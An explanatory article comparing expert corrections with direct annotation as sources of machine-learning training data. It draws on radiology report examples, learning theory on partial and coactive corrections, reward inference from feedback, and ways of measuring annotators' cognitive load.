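# Expert corrections and direct annotation as sources of training data

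## Labels, corrections and the people who supply them

Direct annotation and expert correction are two ways of making training data, the examples a machine learning system learns from. In direct annotation, a person supplies a label, a ranking or an example answer from scratch. In expert correction, a person fixes errors in what a system has already produced. Developers use both methods in medicine, linguistics, robotics and the training of the language models behind chatbots, and both often require time from the same few specialists.

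A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, a program feeds the model an input x, say a chest X-ray, compares its output with the answer y that a person attached to that input, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the person's answer more probable. When the answer is a text, training increases the average of log π(y | x) over the dataset, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the text y given the input x. The procedure's only information about the correct answer is y, so a wrong label affects the parameters as strongly as a right one.

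Wrong labels are common even in famous datasets. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) collects estimated error rates of 5.8% for ImageNet (labelled photographs), 23.9% for TACRED (relations between people, places and organisations in sentences) and as much as 30% for GoEmotions (feelings in short texts).

### Why some labels need a specialist

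For many tasks, crowdworkers (people who take small paid jobs online) label about as well as experts, and Klie and colleagues recommend using them where the task allows. But some tasks need specialist knowledge. Most adults can tell whether a photograph contains a dog, but few can tell whether a grey haze at the base of a lung is fluid. A linguist marking whether each phrase in a German talk refers to something already mentioned, generally known or new to the listener has to choose among about a dozen labels that differ only slightly. For *HelpSteer3*, a large collection of human feedback on language model answers, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) accepted people for the science and coding tasks only if they had relevant qualifications, such as a degree in the field or experience as a software engineer.

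Specialists also make mistakes. For *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) built Flamingo-CXR, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They asked 16 radiologists to look for errors in its reports and in reports by human radiologists, without saying which was which. In both an American and an Indian dataset, the reviewers flagged at least one error in more than 10% of the human reports on abnormal scans. Some of those flags are unfair, because the reviewers saw only a single frontal image, while the radiologists who wrote the reports had the patient's history and earlier scans. The figure therefore mixes real mistakes with statements the reviewers could not check.

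### One scan, several kinds of feedback

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a little fluid around the left lung (a pleural effusion) and a slightly enlarged heart. A radiologist can use this scan to train a report-writing model in several ways.

The radiologist can ignore the machine and write the report from the scan alone. This is called a demonstration, a complete example of the wanted answer. Flamingo-CXR learned from reports that radiologists had written as part of their work. Ticking "effusion: present" on a checklist is also direct annotation. It is much smaller than a report, but it forces an answer. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) starts from the observation that radiology reports systematically leave out findings that are visible on the image, so a report that doesn't mention an effusion is weak evidence that there isn't one.

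A radiologist can also read two drafts and pick the better one, which is a preference comparison. Tanno and colleagues ran blind comparisons of one machine report and one human report, shown in random order, and let radiologists answer that neither was better. Researchers can instead derive the preference from separate ratings of each report. For the RadPref benchmark in *CRIMSON* (2026), three cardiothoracic radiologists rated two candidate reports for each of 100 cases on a scale from 1 ("completely wrong or clinically dangerous") to 5. Unlike a simple choice between drafts, these ratings can show that both are very poor.

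A critique identifies an error without correcting it. For example, a radiologist might mark the sentence "small right pleural effusion" in a draft report as wrong, and perhaps add that the side is wrong, but leave the text unchanged. Usage of the term varies. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) use it for a bare verdict or score on a system's behaviour, whereas the critiques in HelpSteer3 are written comments of two to ten sentences.

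If the radiologist then changes "right" to "left", and "heart size normal" to "heart mildly enlarged", the result is a correction. A correction to text written by a language model is called an edit, and labels that a machine proposes for a person to accept or correct are called pre-annotation. Corrections can do more than fix factual errors. The radiologist who revised machine-written ultrasound reports for *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026) fixed facts, refined phrasing and added clinically relevant details. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), Jeong, Byun and colleagues separate such changes by splitting each revised document into atomic edits, each the smallest change that serves a single intention. The X-ray example contains two atomic edits, one to the side and one to the heart size.

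A partial correction makes only one of the needed changes. For example, a radiologist may fix the side of the effusion in a report but be called away before correcting the sentence about the heart.

| What the radiologist does | Kind of feedback | What the dataset keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the report from the scan | Demonstration | Scan, finished report |
| Ticks "effusion: present" | Label | Scan, label |
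| Picks the better of two drafts | Preference comparison | Scan, preferred draft, rejected draft |
| Marks a wrong sentence | Critique | Scan, draft, marked passage, reason if given |
| Fixes every error in a draft | Correction | Scan, draft, corrected report |
| Fixes some of the errors | Partial correction | Scan, draft, revised report, with no sign that errors remain |

The last two rows are awkward because their records have the same form. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) represent an edit as (x, y, y′), where x is the context, y is the model's draft and y′ is the user's edited text. They point out that y′ may still be far from the best answer. A model that imitates y′ then also learns the remaining mistake about the heart, though the weaker claim that y′ is better than y still holds.

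Preference comparisons and critiques count as direct annotation, even though the person is looking at machine text, because the person supplies a judgment and does not repair the text. Metz and colleagues instead group comparisons with corrections as "relative" feedback, which compares one behaviour with another, and class demonstrations as "absolute". Their division suits someone designing a learning algorithm, but whether the expert repairs anything matters more to someone planning that expert's working day.

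### Cases that strain the definitions

Accepting a draft unchanged should count as a label when the person had to read the draft and had a real chance to object. Misra and colleagues treat acceptance as an "empty edit", in which the edited text y′ is the same as the draft y. Its effect depends on the training method. Supervised learning on y′ makes the accepted draft more probable, but preference learning compares the model's probabilities for y′ and y, so it learns nothing when the two texts are identical. The person may also not have read the draft. Metz and colleagues note that when people are free to stay silent, developers may take silence as agreement. Silence is much weaker evidence than a radiologist's answer to a direct question.

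Many datasets leave out such cases. HelpSteer3 did not send an answer for editing if most annotators had found it perfectly helpful. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), which drew on 35,755 pairs of trainee drafts and final reports from breast imaging, excluded pairs with a Levenshtein distance of 50 or less. That distance is the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "right" to "left" takes only four, so a filter meant to remove trivial pairs can also exclude a pair in which the draft's only error was naming the wrong side of the body.

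A full rewrite leaves the same three-part record as a correction, but it is closer to a demonstration paired with a rejected draft. When a radiologist corrects a draft, the sentences they read and leave unchanged carry some endorsement, but a full rewrite leaves no such sentences. Wang and colleagues avoided full rewrites by withholding from their editors any answer that most annotators had rated not helpful, reasoning that it would need to be rewritten entirely. However, the boundary between heavy editing and rewriting is unclear, and an expert who rewrites a bad draft may still carry over some of it because of anchoring, the pull of a suggested answer on the person checking it.

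Experts can also correct another person's annotation. Schacht, Nischk and colleagues (2025) tested this on the German talks mentioned above in *Cheap Annotation of Complex Information*. Four linguists labelled passages, agreed on a reference version in discussion, and in some rounds corrected a colleague's labels instead of making their own. The correctors' labels matched the reference version with an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.68 for people annotating from scratch. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both wrong and missed labels. Annotation followed by correction also took roughly half the working time of double annotation followed by discussion. The trial was small, with 1,000 annotated expressions, and the four linguists had written the guidelines themselves.

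Correcting a colleague's labels involves inspecting and repairing proposed answers, with the same savings and risks as other correction work. But the information it provides is closer to that of direct annotation. The corrected label gives the right answer without showing where the model goes wrong, because the mistakes were the colleague's.

### What to measure

The choice between corrections and direct annotation depends on four quantities: the information in each example (how far it narrows down what the model should do), the time it takes, the mental effort it takes, and the errors left in the data once the expert has finished. Researchers often discuss mental effort as cognitive load, the share of working memory that a task occupies. Metz and colleagues have a longer list of seven qualities and group time and effort under "ease", noting that the two usually rise together. However, a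 short task can still be exhausting, and hourly pay accounts only for the time.

Errors are the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody has an answer key. The common substitute is inter-annotator agreement: give the same items to two or more people and see how often they coincide. The raw percentage misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Say two radiologists each read 100 scans and each report an effusion in ten. They agree on five scans with an effusion and 85 without, so they agree on 90%. But two people who each said "effusion" at random one time in ten would already agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

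κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the two radiologists, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers have proposed cut-offs for an acceptable kappa, often around 0.8, but Klie and colleagues call them arbitrary.

Annotators can also agree and be wrong, as when two radiologists both overlook an enlarged heart. Agreement hardly works as a measure for demonstrations, since two good reports may share few sentences. Corrections violate its central assumption that people judged independently, so Schacht and colleagues used F1 instead of kappa for their correctors. Pairs of correctors who had started from the same annotation scored 0.95 against each other, while correctors scored 0.80 against the reference version. Most likely,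 the pairs left many of the same questionable labels unchanged.

### Commissioned corrections and everyday ones

Developers pay for some corrections. HelpSteer3 is a large example, with more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five people commented on each answer, and the organisers kept the three comments that agreed most closely. A separate group then edited the answer to follow those comments and summarised the changes, producing 14,461 edited answers. Early on, editors often ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that incentives were the cause, since deleting text is easier than writing it.

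Other corrections are made in the course of ordinary work. A senior radiologist revises a trainee's report because a patient is waiting for it, and the before and after versions stay in the hospital's files. Misra and colleagues argue that such edits cost the developer nothing extra and should be of reasonable quality, because the person making them needs the result. *RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It examined 255 real changes by senior radiologists to trainees' reports on abdominal CT scans. An experienced radiologist fully agreed with 220 of them and judged only 8 incorrect or unnecessary. But 171 of the 255 were additions, and only 55 corrected something the trainee had written. Trainees on night duty often look only for urgent findings, so an addition may reflect the senior radiologist's different task rather than a trainee's mistake.

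People who edit as part of their work also know things that the model does not. Jeong and colleagues studied 30,000 patient encounters in which a commercial product had drafted the clinical note from the recorded conversation. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit, a change that nothing in the model's input supports. The doctor may have seen a new laboratory result or spoken to a nurse. The edit is correct but makes a bad training example, because a model can only reproduce it by making things up. In the researchers' experiments on partly simulated hospital summaries, training on the raw edits increased unsupported content, and removing ungrounded and purely personal edits before training prevented most of the harm.

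A developer who commissions corrections can close that gap by showing the expert exactly what the model saw. Tanno and colleagues did roughly this and had the opposite problem. Their reviewers marked references to earlier scans as errors because they had no earlier scans to look at. Some also replaced a whole sentence with the single word "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), which was clinically more accurate than the draft but made the report read unnaturally.

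## What a correction tells a learning system

If a radiologist labels 500 scans drawn at random from a hospital's files, findings will appear in the labels about as often as they do in the hospital's scans. If 10% of the scans show an effusion, about 50 of the labels will record one. When the radiologist instead corrects a model's draft reports, the data depends on which errors the model makes and which of them the radiologist chooses to fix. If the model finds large effusions reliably but often misses small ones, the corrections will mostly involve small effusions and rarely large ones. Retraining the model changes its errors, so the mix of corrections changes too.

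Most theorems about how many examples a learner needs assume that the examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and none affects another. Corrections violate this assumption even when they are all accurate, so it is not obvious that a learner can rely on them, especially if the expert keeps fixing errors that don't help it learn.

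### Accept everything or fix one part

Dasgupta and Luby (2017) studied this problem in *Learning from partial correction*. In their main example, a biologist helps a program arrange a large set of species into a tree. The whole tree is too big to check, so the program picks six species at random, say dolphin, elephant, mouse, rabbit, whale and zebra, and shows how its current tree groups them. If the grouping is right, the biologist accepts it with one click. If not, the biologist fixes one flaw, for example by stating that the dolphin and the whale belong in a group without the zebra. Six species form 20 possible trios, and the biologist can correct each one separately.

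In general, each round has four steps:

1. The learner selects a hypothesis (a candidate rule) that agrees with all the feedback so far.
2. The program draws a query at random from a fixed distribution. The query has c parts.
3. The expert sees the learner's answers to all c parts.
4. If every answer is right, the expert accepts them all, and the learner gains c correct labels. Otherwise the expert chooses one wrong part and supplies the right answer for it.

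After an expert corrects one of the c parts, the learner infers nothing about the other c − 1, so it doesn't learn errors that the expert left uncorrected. A model trained to imitate the whole revised text would learn them.

The protocol also lets the biologist fix the worst flaw, or the one that is easiest to be sure about, and ignore small mistakes that may disappear once the larger ones are fixed. Dasgupta and Luby expect this freedom to save effort, but they counted only rounds of feedback and left measuring the expert's time to future work.

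### Which error the expert fixes

Their worked example shows how much the expert's choice can matter. The learner has to find a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, above which the answer is "yes". The scale could be a score for how suspicious a scan looks. The true cut-off is 0, so every point above 0 should get a "yes". The learner starts with a cut-off of 1 and moves it down to the lowest point that the expert has labelled "yes".

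Suppose the cut-off has reached 0.8, and the next query contains the points 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The learner gets the first three wrong. Correcting 0.6 would lower the cut-off to 0.6, while correcting 0.1 would lower it to 0.1, because every point above a "yes" must also be a "yes". The correction at 0.1 is much more informative, but the mistake at 0.6 is more glaring because that point lies further above the true cut-off.

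If the c points in each query are random and spread evenly over the scale, the average cut-off after one more round, starting from v, is:

- v − v²/2 if the expert labels a single random point;
- [1 − (1 − v)^(c+1)] / (c + 1) if the expert fixes the lowest wrong point out of c;
- v − [1 − (1 − v)^c (1 + cv)] / (c + 1) if the expert fixes the highest wrong point out of c.

With four points per query, the formulas give these values:

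| Feedback in one round | Average new cut-off, starting from 1 | Average fall in the cut-off, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label for one random point | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| Fix to the lowest of the wrong points | 0.20 | 0.0181 |
| Fix to the highest of the wrong points | 0.80 | 0.0163 |

At the start, fixing the most glaring error teaches the learner less than labeling a random point. This reverses once the cut-off drops below about 0.6. When it reaches 0.1, either kind of fix teaches it more than three random labels. By then the learner is right about 90% of random points, so most random labels teach it nothing, while a correction always fixes an error. But the expert has to look through four points to find that error, so a correction saves time only if checking an answer is quicker than producing one.

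Random queries also protect the learner from an expert's bad choice of which error to correct, because new points keep appearing near the true cut-off. Dasgupta and Luby removed that protection by repeating a single query containing the points 1/c, 2/c and so on up to 1. An expert who always fixes the most glaring error corrects the point at 1, then the one at (c − 1)/c, and so on down. Halving the error takes c/2 rounds, or ten rounds with 20 points. Four labels on randomly chosen points would halve the error with a probability of about 94%, however many points the query has.

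This case is plausible because people naturally fix the worst error first. But the problem arises partly because the learner always keeps the highest cut-off that its feedback allows. If it tried the middle of the remaining range instead, every correction would at least halve that range.

### A guarantee for any expert

Dasgupta and Luby then proved that no way of choosing errors can hold the learner back indefinitely. Let |H| be the number of hypotheses that the learner considers. Let ε be the acceptable error, meaning the probability that a new query contains at least one wrong answer, and let δ be the acceptable risk that the procedure fails. Whatever the expert chooses to fix, the learner reaches an acceptable hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ within a number of rounds of order

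(c / ε) · log(|H| / δ).

The exact limit is 2c · [2 log(|H|/δ)/ε + 1] rounds. With 1,000 hypotheses (|H|), four parts per query (c), an acceptable error of 10% (ε) and a 5% risk of failure (δ), this comes to about 1,600 rounds. This is the worst case, and a helpful expert may need far fewer.

The proof relies on a query with c parts receiving at most c corrections. Once the expert has fixed a part, every later hypothesis agrees with that fix, so the learner never gets that part wrong again. An unhelpful expert can leave the most informative error until last, but can't avoid correcting it forever. The bound includes a factor of c to account for that delay.

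Selecting a new hypothesis after every correction would take a lot of computation if each one required retraining a model. A variant called the stick-with-it algorithm keeps each hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds, long enough to test whether it is good enough. It needs at most 4c hypotheses in total, which in the example above means no more than 16 models and just under 3,200 rounds.

The guarantee assumes that the set of hypotheses is finite and contains the correct rule, that the expert never makes a mistake, that the queries are independent draws from one distribution, and that the learner can always find a hypothesis that fits all past feedback. Neural networks often don't meet the last condition, since training on new corrections can undo old ones. Real experts also make mistakes. If a tired reviewer accepts a query that contains an error, the learner treats the wrong answer as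 a correct label.

How corrections compare with ordinary labelling depends on whether the parts of a query are independent. When the parts are independent random draws, learning from corrections takes at most the same order of rounds as learning from labels on one random part at a time, even with the least helpful expert. When the parts are related, such as consecutive video frames from a single drive, corrections can take up to c times as many rounds as labels on random parts to reach the same accuracy per part.

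Two lower bounds show that the guarantee cannot be improved much. The first uses the cut-off task with only two possible queries. The informative query comes up with probability 2ε, and the learner must see it at least c/2 times, which takes on the order of c/ε rounds. This bound assumes that the expert always fixes the most glaring error, and it requires every hypothesis still consistent with the feedback to be accurate. The second bound, of order c · log|H| / (ε · log c), is within a factor of log c of the guarantee. Each query contains at most one error, so the expert has no choice about what to correct. Learning is slow because the learner always picks the consistent hypothesis furthest from the truth. A sensible learner could do much better in both cases, so the bounds limit what can be guaranteed in general but are not forecasts for a typical project.

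### What an acceptance adds

A single correction usually leaves several rules possible. In *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2023) studied an agent that learns how to perform an action on objects of various shapes and colours. Suppose it acts on a red square and the teacher responds, "no, do it quickly". The rule might apply to red things, to squares, or only to red squares. The correction supports all three, so the agent raises the probability it assigns to each.

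Later feedback helps distinguish between the possible rules. If the agent acts slowly on a red circle and the teacher says "yes", the rule about red things becomes less likely. Developers who keep only the corrections and throw away the accepted outputs lose this evidence, and their model may apply each correction too broadly.

### When the correction is only an improvement

Dasgupta and Luby assume that the expert knows the exact answer for the part they fix, but people often know only that one thing is better than another. Someone using a search engine can't name the best ordering of the results, but may click on the second and fourth links and ignore the first and third. We can infer that the user would have preferred a list with those two results at the top. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) develops a theory for this kind of feedback.

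In each round, the system receives a context x, such as a search query, and presents an answer y. The user returns a better answer ȳ, which may still be well short of the best possible answer y*. The usefulness of an answer to the user is a number U(x, y), which the system never observes. The theory needs some measure of how helpful the user's change was. Feedback is α-informative if

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α · [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)] − ξ,

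where α is between 0 and 1, and ξ (the slack) covers cases in which the user falls short. Suppose a draft is worth 40 points and the best possible version is worth 100. With α = 0.25, the user has to close a quarter of the 60-point gap, so the revised draft must be worth at least 55. If it is worth only 50, the slack is 5.

The learning algorithm, the preference perceptron, is very simple. It describes each answer by a list of numbers φ(x, y), called features, and scores the answer by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. It presents the answer with the highest score and then updates its weights w:

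w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y).

If the user moves recent pages up the list, the weight on recency rises. Accepting an answer unchanged has no effect, as in other preference learning. In the partial correction protocol, however, accepting an answer unchanged gives the learner c labels at once.

Shivaswamy and Joachims measured success by average regret, the average gap in usefulness between the best possible answer and the one presented. They assumed that the user's true utility is also a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights w*. If R is the greatest length that a feature list can have, then after T rounds

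average regret ≤ (total slack) / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T).

In the proof, the length of the weight vector grows slowly, to at most 2R√T, because the algorithm always presents the answer it currently scores highest. Each improvement by the user moves the weights towards w* by exactly the amount of usefulness gained, so the total gain can't exceed 2R√T · ‖w*‖. Since each gain closes at least a fraction α of the gap, apart from the slack, this also limits the total regret.

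When there is no slack, the bound on average regret falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The bound is larger when corrections are weaker. Reducing α from 1 to 0.1 makes it ten times larger, and compensating for that takes 100 times as many rounds. In a test on Yahoo search data with simulated users, the actual difference in regret between these two values of α was much smaller than tenfold, because many of the "weak" corrections improved the ranking by more than the required minimum.

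Shivaswamy and Joachims constructed a case in which no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate, even though the user returns the perfect answer in every round. In the worst case, then, replacing partial improvements with complete expert answers improves the constant in the bound but not the rate.

Slack is harder to overcome, because if bad corrections keep arriving at a steady rate, the first term of the bound stays above zero however long training lasts. To see how often users' feedback is misleading, the researchers reanalysed an earlier study in which 16 undergraduates answered questions with Google. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list and compared the new ranking with judgments by five assessors. The new ranking was better for about 60% of the queries, worse for about 10%, and unchanged for most of the rest. The clicks were still informative when students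 had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order. But this feedback was inferred from clicks, and a specialist's deliberate corrections may be more or less reliable.

Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, extended the α-informative assumption to other kinds of feedback, including chosen actions, preferences and rough instructions such as "avoid doors". If their assumptions hold, total regret again grows in proportion to √T/α. Their simulated teachers stepped in only when the robot's behaviour was bad enough to pass a threshold, so the absence of feedback meant that the behaviour was good enough. In two of three simulated homes, learning levelled off while the robot was still some way from the teacher's ideal, which the researchers attributed to too high a threshold. A system that learns only from corrections gets no signal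 to improve once its teacher stops giving them. Misra and colleagues have begun to develop a comparable theory for edits to text written by language models.

### Corrections as choices that reveal a reward

In coactive learning, the learner infers from a correction only that the new version is better than the old one. A learner can sometimes infer more by considering what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) built a general account of human feedback on this idea in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They assume that the person has in mind a reward function r, which gives every possible behaviour a score. The learner can't see r, but each piece of feedback is a choice that r influenced.

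To interpret a choice, the learner needs two things. One is the set C of options that the person had. The other is a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into a behaviour that the reward function can score. Pressing a robot's off switch, for instance, translates into "do what the robot did up to now, then stay still". The probability that the person picks option c* is then

P(c* | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))),

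where the sum runs over all the options in C. The number β describes how reliably the person picks good options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best. If there are two options and one is worth a point more than the other, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The learner starts with some beliefs about which reward functions are likely and uses this formula to update them after each choice.

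Suppose a robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm 10 centimetres closer to the table. Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to interpret such a correction. The simpler one, which they call "improvement", compares only the robot's original path with the improved path, so the learner concludes that the lower path is better. The other compares the person's push with every push they might have made, so the learner also concludes that 10 centimetres is probably better than 5 or 20. To make this comparison, the learner works out how each push would bend the rest of the path while keeping the start and end points fixed.

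The second interpretation yields much more information from the same push, but it can be wrong. If the person couldn't reach any further, the push isn't evidence against a path 20 centimetres lower. Likewise, a radiologist who changes one word of a report may not have had time to rewrite the sentence.

Jeon and colleagues compared kinds of feedback using a small grid in which a robot has to reach a goal and may cross a rug on the way. A comparison between two paths ruled out half of the possible reward functions. A demonstration ruled out more, because the person implicitly preferred it to every other path. Corrections can only give information about things that the available changes affect. In the grid, a correction revealed roughly as much about the rug as the demonstration did, but nothing about the goal, because every corrected path still ended there.

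The framework also makes it possible to choose the kind of feedback that should reveal the most about the reward, taking into account the human time each kind takes. In the researchers' simulations, demonstrations worked best early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The person's choice of feedback can also be informative. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably thinks a quick correction wouldn't have fixed the behaviour.

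### Whether comparisons narrow the reward more

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same framework to rank kinds of feedback. They proved that comparisons narrow down the possible reward functions strictly more than corrections do, but this result has little bearing on how to spend an expert's time.

Their reward functions are weighted sums of features, with unknown weights w. Let Φ(ξ) be the total features of a path ξ, with later steps counting for less. If a perfectly reliable teacher prefers the path ξ⁺ to the path ξ⁻, the weights must satisfy

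w · [Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)] ≥ 0.

Each such inequality rules out part of the space of possible weights. The smaller the remaining region, the more precisely the learner can estimate the reward.

The proposition assumes unlimited feedback. It contrasts the region that remains after comparing all possible pairs of paths with the region that remains after all possible corrections. In this model, a correction is a comparison between an original path and a corrected one that begins in the same place. The complete set of comparisons therefore includes every correction and can't be less informative than the corrections alone. To show that it is strictly more informative, Larian and colleagues need at least two starting points, and at least one preference between paths from different starting points that the corrections don't already imply. If every path begins in the same place, the advantage can disappear.

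The proposition therefore does not show which is better after 20 comparisons and 20 corrections. The researchers tested this separately in a small grid world with two features, using 1 to 20 randomly selected pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every amount of feedback. Comparisons came second and had nearly caught up by 15 to 20 queries. Corrections were third, and emergency stops were last. Repeated corrections tended to cut the space in similar directions, so they soon added little.

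This is better evidence against corrections, but it partly reflects how the researchers modelled them. They used the modest "improvement" interpretation, in which each correction contributes a single inequality, "the new path is better than the old one". Each demonstration contributed many inequalities, because they assumed that every action in it was the best available. If they could also assume that the person had chosen the best possible correction, each correction would rule out more possibilities. The queries were also random, whereas a human teacher would tend to correct serious mistakes.

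The ranking also changed when the researchers tested the resulting behaviour instead of measuring the remaining region. In a second grid world, which contained lava, randomly chosen emergency stops led to better behaviour than randomly chosen comparisons. Stops happened just before the agent entered the lava, where the reward mattered most, while random pairs of paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava. When an algorithm picked the environments and queries, all four kinds of feedback led to optimal behaviour in new layouts of the simpler grid.

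The study does not compare the two methods over equal amounts of a person's time. A comparison requires watching two paths, and a correction requires watching one and repairing it. If a correction took three times as long as a comparison, 20 comparisons would take about as long as seven corrections, and the case for comparisons would be stronger. If watching took most of the time, corrections might be faster.

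Larian and colleagues proved that if an environment never produces certain differences in features, even unlimited feedback there can't reveal how much those differences matter. For example, a robot that has only worked in rooms without stairs can't learn from corrections in those rooms how its owner feels about stairs.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on more realistic learning problems, though still without people. It compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six of the environments involved moving a simulated body, such as a walking humanoid, three were driving tasks, and one was a robot arm task. The researchers knew the true reward in each environment, so they could generate feedback automatically and check the results.

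They collected 10,000 short segments of behaviour, each up to 50 steps long, from agents at various stages of training. From these they generated ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons between segments, demonstrations and corrections. They also generated "descriptions", which assigned a score to a cluster of similar situations and actions, and "descriptive preferences", which compared two such clusters. For each kind of feedback, they trained a neural network to predict the reward, used its predictions to train a new agent, and measured how much true reward that agent earned.

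The two kinds of feedback based on descriptions usually did best, but demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Comparisons, the standard choice for training language models, had no general advantage. In three environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback did as well as the experts that supplied it. In others, such as a four-legged walking task, agents trained on feedback did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

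The success of descriptions warrants some caution because the simulation gave each cluster its true average reward. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult.

The reward predictions learned from corrections and demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than those from other feedback. Agents could still perform well despite the poor match, and in the humanoid task they came close to expert performance. In early trials on a single running task, corrections were the weakest of five kinds of feedback. Every pair of feedback types that left out corrections did better than either type alone. Adding moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly those trained on corrections. The researchers suggest that noise mostly scrambles pairs of similar quality, so the model learns mainly from pairs with a clear difference.

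The way the simulation produced corrections may explain some of this. To correct a segment, the researchers returned to its first moment, let an expert agent act from there, and kept the result if it earned more reward. The same expert segments also served as demonstrations, except that the learner compared corrections with the original segment and demonstrations with random behaviour. A radiologist who changes one wrong word also shows where the error was, but these corrections didn't, because they replaced the whole segment.

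The study used 10,000 items of each kind of feedback and had no human working time to measure. In practice, an expert might be able to rate many segments in the time it takes to correct one. The simulated errors were also simple, because the researchers added random noise of comparable size to each kind of feedback. Human mistakes may differ with the kind of feedback. Someone comparing two segments may click on the wrong one, while someone making a correction may overlook the error.

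## Measuring mental effort across kinds of feedback

Human experts get tired, unlike simulated teachers, so they may give less feedback or make more mistakes when a kind of feedback takes much more mental effort. Researchers have measured this effort by asking people to teach a system in different ways, and their results seem to conflict. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) found that people struggled most with picking out the best part of a system's output, a task closely related to correction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) found that correcting a team of drones was much less demanding than controlling it.

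### What cognitive load means

Cognitive load is a term from educational psychology for the share of working memory that a task occupies. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 1998) sets out the underlying theory, which distinguishes working memory from long-term memory. Working memory has a small capacity and holds what a person is currently thinking about. Long-term memory is practically unlimited and stores schemas, organised pieces of knowledge that a person can apply with varying amounts of conscious effort.

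*Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues, 2026), a review that Sweller co-wrote, puts the usual limit of working memory at about seven unfamiliar items. The limit hardly applies to familiar material, because people can recall many details as a single chunk. A medical student reading a chest X-ray may have to think separately about the outline of the heart, the edges of the lungs and the patient's position. An experienced radiologist recognises the whole pattern at once, so the same scan puts a much lighter load on them.

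Cognitive load theory divides load by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself and depends mainly on how many elements a person has to consider together. Extraneous load comes from avoidable flaws in presentation, such as showing a scan and its draft report in separate windows.

Mental load is distinct from time, difficulty, fatigue and physical effort. Tracing the outline of a lung takes longer than deciding whether a faint shadow is fluid, but it probably needs less working memory. A hard scan takes little mental effort if the person gives up and guesses. Fatigue builds up over a session and can carry over into the next task. Pushing a heavy robot arm can strain a person's shoulders while requiring little thought.

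Darejeh and colleagues also distinguish cognitive load from mental workload, the ergonomic concept of the strain a task puts on an operator. Studies of human feedback are closer to the ergonomic tradition, even when they use the term "cognitive load", because their participants are there to teach rather than learn.

### Four imperfect measures

Researchers cannot observe working memory directly, so they rely on indirect signs and have not settled on a standard one. Across the 87 usability experiments that Darejeh and colleagues reviewed, the most common methods were performance measures (19%), the NASA-TLX questionnaire (12%) and tracking where people's eyes rest (11%).

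Researchers can measure mental effort by giving people a simple secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever a circle changes colour. If the main task takes up most of their working memory, they should react more slowly. This method records load during the work and doesn't depend on people's opinions. But Esmaeili Bijarsari (2021), in *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations*, found that researchers usually invent a new secondary task for each study and rarely check that it measures what they intend, so results are hard to compare. The two tasks can also compete for the same eyes or hands, and people get better at multitasking with practice. *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* (2017) points out that the secondary task also disturbs the main one and adds load of its own.

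The Paas scale is a single question about how much mental effort a task took, usually with nine possible answers. People can answer it in seconds, and *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* defends it as sensitive to small differences. However, people answer from memory, and two people may rate the same effort differently. A single rating given after a series of problems also tends to be higher than the average of ratings given after each one.

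Self-reported mental load tracks task difficulty only loosely. In *GazeMind* (2026), people rated their load as low, moderate or high on tasks at three levels of difficulty, and the correlation between rating and difficulty was 0.45. They rated 71% of the easy trials as low in load, but only 45% of the hard trials as high. Some of this mismatch may reflect real differences in load, since a hard task needn't load everyone equally.

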